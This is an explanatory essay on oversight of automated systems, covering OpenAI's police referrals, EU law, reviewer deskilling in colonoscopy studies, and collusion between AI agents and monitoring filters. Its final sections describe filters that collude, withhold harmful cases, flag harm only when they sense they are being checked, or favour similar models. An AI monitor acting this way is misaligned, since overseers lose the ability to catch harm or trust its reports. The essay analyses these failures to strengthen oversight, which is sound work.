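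In a letter dated 26 February 2026, OpenAI described several changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider a risk imminent. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have referred the account under these rules. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and said it would periodically check the thresholds of its automated systems.

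The letter dates the looser criteria to "several months ago", and Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. The date matters because the company might have re-examined old cases when the rules changed. The minister said OpenAI would now do so, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Decisions made under an old standard remain in place unless someone reviews them under the new one.

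OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the steps from an automated flag to a police referral. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the investigation reveals an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post mentions no appeal against a referral. By the time a user learned of a referral, the police would already have the information.

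Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to the police or other law enforcement agencies over 200 times (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to charges, so readers can't tell from this number how far the threshold for referral has moved or how often a referral was justified. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including referral counts by country.

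One of the two examples OpenAI linked to shows how hard it can be to classify a referral afterwards. Brazilian police arrested a farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The fact that no murder took place doesn't show whether the referral prevented one.

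US law requires companies to report child abuse material once they know of it, whereas OpenAI sets its own standard for threats of violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. A reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image, but has to predict whether a person will act on a violent message.

Some critics of OpenAI's decision don't want the company to report many more people. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that AI companies should be more open about how they handle these cases. Outsiders could then judge the standard for reporting people, which matters more than any single decision because it determines the outcome of every close case.

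### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Removing a single post will rarely have effects that serious, but closing an account that someone's business depends on might.

The right has three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In those cases the law allows the first arrangement in the table above, in which the machine decides and people hear appeals, so someone who doesn't ask for human review may never get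 it.

A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" on an automated decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who can only record an objection would fail that test, and a reviewer who has only seconds for each case might fail it too.

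The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the bank can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would not count as having made a decision.

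The same reasoning could apply to a moderation filter that scores accounts and leaves human reviewers to decide whether to close them. If the reviewers nearly always follow the scores, the scoring may count as the decision, even if the reviewers are formally responsible for it. But the judgment concerned two separate companies and a loan, and it is unclear how far it extends to a filter and a reviewer inside one company.

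Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users complain free of charge about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Users must have at least six months after the decision to do so. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the process can correct misses as well as false alarms. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

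"Supervision" rules out an appeals process with no people in it, but it doesn't expressly require a person to read every complaint. A platform might argue that having staff check a sample of an AI's decisions counts as supervision. The Hansons ran their business from Portugal, so this rule should have covered their appeal. Whether Meta broke it depends on what role staff played in the decision behind the automated reply. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21, even after the platform's own process has ended.

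Article 18 of the same Act concerns cases like Tumbler Ridge. A company that hosts users' content must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a likely future crime. "Suspicion" is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". The duty applies in the EU, not Canada, and it is debatable whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

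Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of high-risk AI systems rather than individual decisions. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions.

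EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Ordinary content moderation and coding agents aren't listed in Annex III, so most of the monitoring systems described so far would remain outside Article 14 even after those dates.

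### Whether required oversight helps

A legal duty to involve people assumes that they can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the intended oversight.

Green also objects that the requirement for human oversight can do harm. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching, while the people who chose the algorithm avoid scrutiny. Because oversight is promised, a government may even adopt a system it would have rejected as too unreliable to run alone.

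Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject the plan. This would move the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that oversight fails, to the organisation that relies on it. Green doesn't conclude that algorithms should run without people.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that weak reviewers are a reason to improve the conditions of review. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are fallible. He compares them to officials in a democracy, whom voters constrain with limited terms, shared decisions and a duty to give reasons instead of trusting them blindly. Some provisions of the AI Act fit this approach by requiring organisations that use high-risk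 systems to give overseers training, authority and support.

Another reply is that human review can serve a purpose besides accuracy. A person who loses an account because of an unexplained score may be owed a hearing, even if hearings seldom change the result. This is a good argument for appeals but a weak one for approval prompts, which hardly anyone regards as a right.

The evidence so far supports Green's view of routine approval. A law that only required approvals like those of Anthropic's testers would add very little safety. Appeals work better. EU platforms reversed about 50 million decisions after users complained, and those mistakes could have stood if nobody had been required to reconsider them. Users had picked out those cases and could explain what the platform had got wrong, whereas a reviewer facing a stream of mostly harmless commands has to work that out alone.

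Green's test would also have been useful at Meta and OpenAI. Before cutting its review teams, Meta could have published the share of wrongful bans that its appeals process corrects. OpenAI could have tested its referral standard on past cases with known outcomes, including ones where a person made similar threats but never acted on them. Neither exercise requires a new law, but without one, each company decides whether to do it and how much to publish.

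## Whether reviewers lose skill when a filter handles most cases

A reviewer who can no longer judge a case without a filter has little use for the authority to overrule it. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after a machine takes over part of the task. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why it might happen in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails.

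Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. An operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but may have spent months watching instead of practising. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build it up by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.

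A decline in reviewers' skill may stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automatic system used to do the work by hand. Bainbridge wrote that such systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations couldn't be expected to have. A moderator who read unfiltered posts for ten years may handle the filter's hardest cases well, but moderators hired later won't get that practice.

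Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with examples but doesn't measure how fast skill fades. It also mainly concerns systems that rarely need a person, whereas many filters send people hard cases every day. Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. Operators of the most reliable systems seldom have to step in, so they may need the most training.

### How a filter could weaken a reviewer

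A filter can erode reviewers' skill most simply by leaving them too few cases. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, the filter reduced the number of decisions that reached a user from 720 to 3. Moderators on a large platform, by contrast, rarely run out of cases. Because the filter also makes harmful cases much more common in their queue, they get far more practice at recognising harm than they would from unfiltered posts.

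When a filter handles the easy cases, reviewers lose examples that help them keep their standards steady. If two reviewers disagree about an obvious threat, one of them has probably drifted from the rules. That drift is harder to notice in a queue without obvious cases, since reviewers may disagree about a borderline post simply because it is hard to judge.

Reviewers may also forget what ordinary outputs look like. Someone who sees only flagged commands has little basis for deciding whether a strange-looking command is routine in that kind of project. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes a similar problem among red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults. They repeatedly see the worst content a system can produce, which isn't representative of its other outputs. The paper suggests occasionally showing them creative and positive outputs, though the aim is to protect their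 mental health rather than their accuracy.

Reviewers can also lose feedback on their decisions. If a reviewer allows a command that destroys a database, somebody will probably find out, but if the reviewer blocks a harmless command, there may be no outcome to learn from. Similarly, when a colleague reverses a moderator's decision on appeal, the moderator may never hear about it.

A filter can take over the work that newcomers learn from. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises the concern that automating entry-level security tasks may remove the usual training route. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an example of this route from a fourteen-month field study at a university's security operations centre. Between 10 and 20 student analysts worked there at any time, mostly on first-level alerts. They gathered evidence, decided which activity was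 harmless and escalated the rest.

Students working as analysts at the university needed formal procedures and local knowledge of its systems, users and recurring alerts. If a filter closed all the routine alerts, new analysts would have to gain that local knowledge some other way.

### Unaided detection in Poland

The strongest field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

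*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether AI was used. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

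Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before it was introduced.

Differences between the earlier and later patients could explain part of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower for the later patients. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

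Workload is another possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried. But Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to do more of the diagnostic examinations that the study counted. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether they hurried.

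Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 and 3.8 at the other two. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which results slip back after an unusually good period. But results should also recover after an unusually bad period, and no centre improved.

Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. In an eye-tracking experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, which fits that explanation. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term version of this "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part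 of a task, people practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the Polish result a contested first signal. They note that detection of advanced adenomas didn't decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is limited because the doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations, too few to reveal a modest change. The drop in overall detection is large enough to take seriously, but the Polish study can't show that AI caused it, or that the doctors had lost skill rather than become less attentive.

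### Results from Norway and from trainees

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers removed it. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

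| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed reliably from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

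The less experienced doctors' result is harder to interpret. They had an average of about 17 months of practice between their first and last phases, and the resulting improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it may also have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

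The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when researchers assessed their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A doctor who relies on the AI's marks in some examinations might look less carefully in those without them, then recover once the marks stop for good.

The timing in the Polish study is more relevant to monitoring, because reviewers have to catch a filter's mistakes while the filter is still in use. Being able to recover their skill after several months without the filter would help little.

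Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could offset some deskilling.

People who learn with AI from the beginning may even perform better when they later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 examinations without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%.

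Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only six doctors at one centre. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Even if doctors' true rates typically differed from the average by only 5 percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three would often differ by 4 points or more. The AI-trained group may have included better doctors or had better mentors.

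The proposed explanation is still useful for designing training. The AI marked suspicious areas during the examination, so trainees got immediate feedback and had to check each mark themselves. Orzeszko and colleagues think that even false alarms may have taught them to look more carefully. Trainees would not learn this way from a filter that removes cases before they see them.

### From assistance to filtering

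Colonoscopy AI assists with every examination, and the doctor still inspects the whole bowel, whereas a monitoring filter removes most cases before reviewers see them. Reviewers get no practice on the removed cases, but they may have to judge the remaining ones without help. They could develop the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen if the filter highlights the suspicious line and they stop reading the others. This can't happen if the filter passes on cases without explanation.

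The Polish result is therefore a better guide to reviewers who work with a filter's explanations than to those who only receive its difficult cases. For the second group, no longer seeing easy and ordinary cases may matter more, and the colonoscopy studies didn't test that.

Margondai and colleagues summarise research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Aviation is a closer comparison in this respect, because reviewing an agent's commands depends on those mental skills. But they also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, so handing part of a task to a machine doesn't always make people worse at the rest.

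There is very little direct evidence about skill loss among content moderators, security analysts or people who review AI outputs. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of their unaided accuracy before and after a filter took over most of their cases. Even in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention in only one study, the Polish one.

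Most of the literature on monitoring consists of warnings. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that concern for moderators' welfare led to more automation, often at the expense of their expertise, and that the same could happen to red-teamers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people who oversee AI agents may lose the skills and knowledge they need, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

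*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) measured confidence rather than skill. Over three rounds of a survey, as participants used AI more, their confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. They may have become less able, or more realistic about what they could do.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

One remedy is to reserve a random share of cases for people to decide alone. Bainbridge similarly proposed a short period of manual control in every shift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping some decisions for people to maintain their skills and provide training data for the AI.

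The Polish centres had, in effect, a very large reserve of unaided work, since the AI was off for 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47%). Unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. The fall might have been larger without the reserve, but the study had no comparison group that used AI every time.

Reserving cases for reviewers also adds a lot of work when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million outputs, a random 1% would add 10,000 reviews to a queue of about 5,100 and include about one harmful case. Reviewers would see many ordinary outputs but get almost no practice at catching harm. An operator already needs audit samples to estimate misses, and these can provide the same exposure without adding more reviews.

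To give reviewers practice with harmful cases, the operator could instead hide the filter's explanation for one in ten queued cases. That would provide about 510 cases, nine or ten of them harmful, without adding any reviews. The software could keep the filter's verdict hidden and ask for a second opinion before releasing anything the filter had rated as very dangerous. Even without the explanation, the flag could still influence reviewers.

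Practice on old cases with known answers is probably better value. Thirty cases a week, at a minute each, would take a little over 1% of a 40-hour week. An operator could choose the mix of easy, ordinary and harmful cases that reviewers need, and explain each answer immediately. New reviewers could practice on the same cases to make up for some of the entry-level work that the filter has taken over.

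Both Bainbridge's account of learning and the trainee study support using feedback, although neither tested this kind of exercise. Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses for faults that no simulator can reproduce. A reviewer of agents might, for example, practise finding out what an unfamiliar command would change before deciding whether to allow it.

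Rotation would move people between the queue, appeals, audits and investigations of past failures. Moderators can learn from appeals where the first decision went wrong, and from audits what ordinary outputs look like. But they need time to get used to each job. Bainbridge reported that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The same preparation would take 3% to 6% of an eight-hour day. None of the colonoscopy studies tested rotation, so the case for it is based only on reasoning.

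Regularly testing reviewers without the filter can show whether the other remedies are working, though it doesn't restore skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds a comparison in which reviewers first judge past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, and the operator then measures what they catch under a normal workload. If reviewers do poorly only under the normal workload, that would suggest overload or fatigue rather than lost skill.

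These tests need many harmful cases to detect a loss of skill. Suppose reviewers' unaided catch rate falls from 80% to 63%, the same proportional drop as in Poland. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the operator would need about 110 harmful cases in each of two tests. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 in each. Tracking a team is therefore more practical than judging one person from a short quiz. The share of harmful cases also has to stay the same from test to test, because people miss more of them when they are rarer.

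A company should first test its reviewers before it introduces the filter. In the later period of the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. Taken alone, that difference seems to favor AI, though it could be due to chance. But the doctors had done better unaided in the earlier period, when they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. A company that first compares its reviewers with and without a filter after months of use could likewise credit the filter with repairing a loss it had caused.

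### When a better filter makes up for lost skill

People no longer practise many skills that machines have taken over, and often nobody suffers for it. If a filter catches more harm than reviewers ever did and is always available, their ability to work without it may not matter much. Van de Sande and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that a shift in skills is unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve what people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

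A reliable AI can make up for lost skill only if doctors using it detect more than they did before it was introduced. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7% across 44 randomised trials. Suppose doctors who had grown used to the AI found adenomas in only 30.7% of examinations without it, a loss of six percentage points, as in Poland. On average, they would still find adenomas more often than before if the AI worked more than 43% of the time. But the Polish doctors found adenomas less often even with the AI than they had before its introduction, so on those figures even an AI that always worked would not make up for the loss.

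The argument is also weaker when reviewers are still part of the everyday process. In the million-output example, the filter and the reviewer together stopped 76 of 100 harmful outputs. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 63%, the two would stop 60, even though the filter was working as before. The argument applies best to cases the filter decides alone, and least to a queue of cases it couldn't decide.

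Even where the filter normally works alone, its average availability can be a misleading guide to how much lost reviewer skill matters. Suppose the filter is down 1% of the time, and the reviewers who take over catch 30% of harmful outputs, where they once caught 50%. If outages are unrelated to when harmful outputs arrive, the lost skill lowers the overall share caught by 0.2 percentage points. If an attacker disables the filter and half of all harmful outputs arrive during the outage, the lost skill lowers that share by 10 points. In the Science Media Centre reactions, the computer scientist Catherine Menon warned that a cyber-attack could suddenly deprive doctors of AI support.

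A filter may keep running while it misses a new kind of harm. This failure is harder to notice than an outage, so people may not know they need to take over. Bainbridge described automatic controls that compensated for a growing fault and concealed it until it was too late to correct. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A filter can't flag harm it doesn't detect, so someone has to be able to recognise harm without it.

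Operators also rely on people to label audit samples and the data used to train filters. If a filter wrongly classifies a harmful code word as harmless and reviewers gradually come to do the same, they will label posts that use it harmless in an audit. The filter's measured miss rate will then fall even though it catches no more harmful posts. So an operator who plans to rely on the filter because it outperforms people still needs some reviewers whose judgement doesn't depend on it.

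## Collusion and shared blind spots between the monitored AI, the filter and the reviewer

Even reviewers with good judgement depend on the filter to send them the harmful cases. If a coding agent copies a customer list to an address outside the company and the filter allows the command, the case never enters the review queue, so the reviewer can't tell why the filter allowed it.

The filter may have recognised the harm and allowed the command in order to help the agent, which would be collusion. It may have been lenient because the command resembled what it would have written itself. Or both models may have mistaken the address for one of the company's own, in which case their errors are correlated but neither model intended to hide anything.

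| Explanation | Did the filter recognise the harm? | Would it flag the same command from an unrelated AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Yes | Probably |
| Leniency | It underrated the harm | More often |
| Correlated errors | No | No |

An operator can test for leniency by showing the filter the same harmful command twice, labeled once as the work of a similar model and once as the work of a different one. If the filter misses the harm both times, a shared error is a more likely cause than leniency. Collusion is the hardest of the three to test for, because a colluding filter might flag harmful commands whenever it detects signs that its decisions will be checked.

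The remedies also differ. Hiding who wrote the command may reduce leniency, but it won't help a filter that has no information about which addresses belong to the company.

### When the filter decides what people see

A filter that controls escalation is a single point of failure, because reviewers never see what it withholds. In the earlier example of a million outputs, reviewers received 95 harmful outputs and stopped 76. If the filter withholds 60 of those 95, reviewers who still catch 80% of the harmful outputs they receive will stop only 28.

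The operator would see confirmed harmful outputs fall from 76 to 28, which could easily look like an improvement in the agent's behaviour. A dishonest reviewer who released the same 60 outputs would leave more evidence, because the filter's flags would remain in the record and a colleague could examine them again.

Adding automated layers doesn't remove the problem if each layer can close a case. OpenAI's internal cascade has four layers before people respond. If each layer passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, independently of the others, people would see only about 81% of them. A single layer that deliberately withheld harmful cases could keep them from reaching people even if the other three worked correctly.

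### Why a supervisor might stay silent

Economists have studied this problem in human organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that led to a well-known 1986 article, models an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner can't observe how hard the worker tries, but the supervisor can learn something about it and reports to the owner.

In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts arrived. If the engineer and the worker can't make a secret deal, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the number of faulty parts.

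This changes if the worker and the engineer can make a secret deal. Each fault the engineer reports costs the worker money, so the worker can offer the engineer part of that money to report fewer. If the engineer can always under-report and the owner has no other evidence of quality, the reports become worthless however much the owner pays for them, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

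According to Tirole, the owner can discourage the engineer from hiding faults by tying the engineer's pay to a result that the owner can observe and that depends on quality, such as customers' complaints. AI monitoring often lacks such a result.

A worker can offer a supervisor something other than money in return for collusion. Tirole cites studies by the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a public accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and gave their superiors little reliable information. Long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and Tirole gives this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

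A programmer and a coding agent can end up in a similar position without any deal, because both want the task finished. Two copies of one AI model might also collude without a payment. In Tirole's model, the engineer has to be paid to stay silent because the engineer doesn't care about the worker's wages. If a filter and an agent shared a hidden goal, the filter would advance its own goal by staying silent, and the owner would have no payment to look for.

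Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor's agreement to misreport what it found from an agreement not to monitor at all. A filter that suppresses a flag may leave a high score in its log, but one that never examined the command leaves no score for an investigator to find.

### When a side deal pays

A small calculation shows when silence is profitable. Suppose an honest report would cost the worker a penalty $L$ and earn the engineer a reward $w$. The owner has an honest outsider re-check a random share $q$ of the reports. A re-check always exposes a false report, and then the worker pays $L$ and the engineer pays a fine $F$.

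Between them, the two receive $w-L$ if the engineer is honest and an average of $-q(L+F)$ if the engineer is silent. A side deal therefore pays when

$$q < \frac{L-w}{L+F}$$

With a penalty of 100, a reward of 20 and a fine of 300, the two of them together lose 80 by being honest. If the owner re-checks 10% of reports, they lose only 40 on average by staying silent, so they can split a gain of 40. That gain disappears when the owner re-checks 20%. At 30%, they lose an average of 120 by staying silent, and no bribe can make both better off.

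| Worker's penalty | Engineer's reward for honesty | Engineer's fine | Re-check rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 100 | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 500 | 20 | 300 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 0% |

Raising the worker's penalty from 100 to 500 makes the problem worse, because the worker can afford a larger bribe. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found the same effect in a model of shareholders, a manager and auditors. They concluded that the strongest possible deterrent isn't the best policy, even when there is no limit on punishments.

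Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are honest but expensive. In AI monitoring, the filter resembles an internal auditor because it is cheap enough to check everything. A person who reads a random selection of the original records is closer to an external auditor.

The fine is the weakest part of the comparison. A human reviewer who hides violations can lose their job, but it is unclear what would deter an AI filter. The fine in the example would also have to be about 80,000, or 800 times the worker's penalty, if an operator can re-check only 0.1% of outputs. Random re-checks of an AI filter are therefore more useful for detecting withheld cases than for deterring the filter from withholding them.

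### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a set of remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

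Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out properly, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Under the existing rules, dishonest auditors could lose their licence, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. In terms of the formula, the rules set a fine, but auditors had little reason to expect a re-check.

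The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the old rules and changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
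- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by 80%, to about 6% of audits. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties.

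Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the auditor's work. If re-checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but it comes from comparisons they didn't randomise.

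AI companies usually choose, pay for and configure the filters that monitor their own models, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors before the reform. The obvious equivalent of that reform is to give those choices to people who don't benefit when a filter flags little. Re-checking is harder for AI, however. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution from the same chimney again, but someone who re-checks an agent's session often has to rely on judgement, and may miss the same subtle harm that the filter missed. Few operators could also afford to re-check 20% of outputs.

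### Leniency towards similar models

There is better evidence for leniency and shared errors between AI models than for collusion. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how far their mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

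$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they matched on 91% instead, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a refined version of this measure that accounts for each model's confidence and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

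Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for each model's accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

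Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But the judges had no answer key. A judge that has learned a false claim will mark it as correct, and similar models are more likely to make the same claim. Correlated errors could therefore produce the same pattern even if judges were no more lenient towards similar models.

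*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) separates the two better because it keeps the action the same. AI models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed they had taken it themselves than when its origin was presented neutrally. The effect was strongest when the model really had just taken the action, and weaker when a person or another model had written it.

This can mislead operators who test filters on prepared examples. Suppose a monitor scores risk from 1 to 10 and flags anything that reaches 7. If it scores its own recent actions one point too low, an action that deserves a 7 will get a 6 and pass unflagged. A test on other models' actions wouldn't reveal the problem, so the operator might set the threshold too high.

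A simple precaution is to run the filter in a separate conversation and show it the action without saying who took it, as in the experiment's neutral condition. This can't correct errors the filter would make regardless of who took the action.

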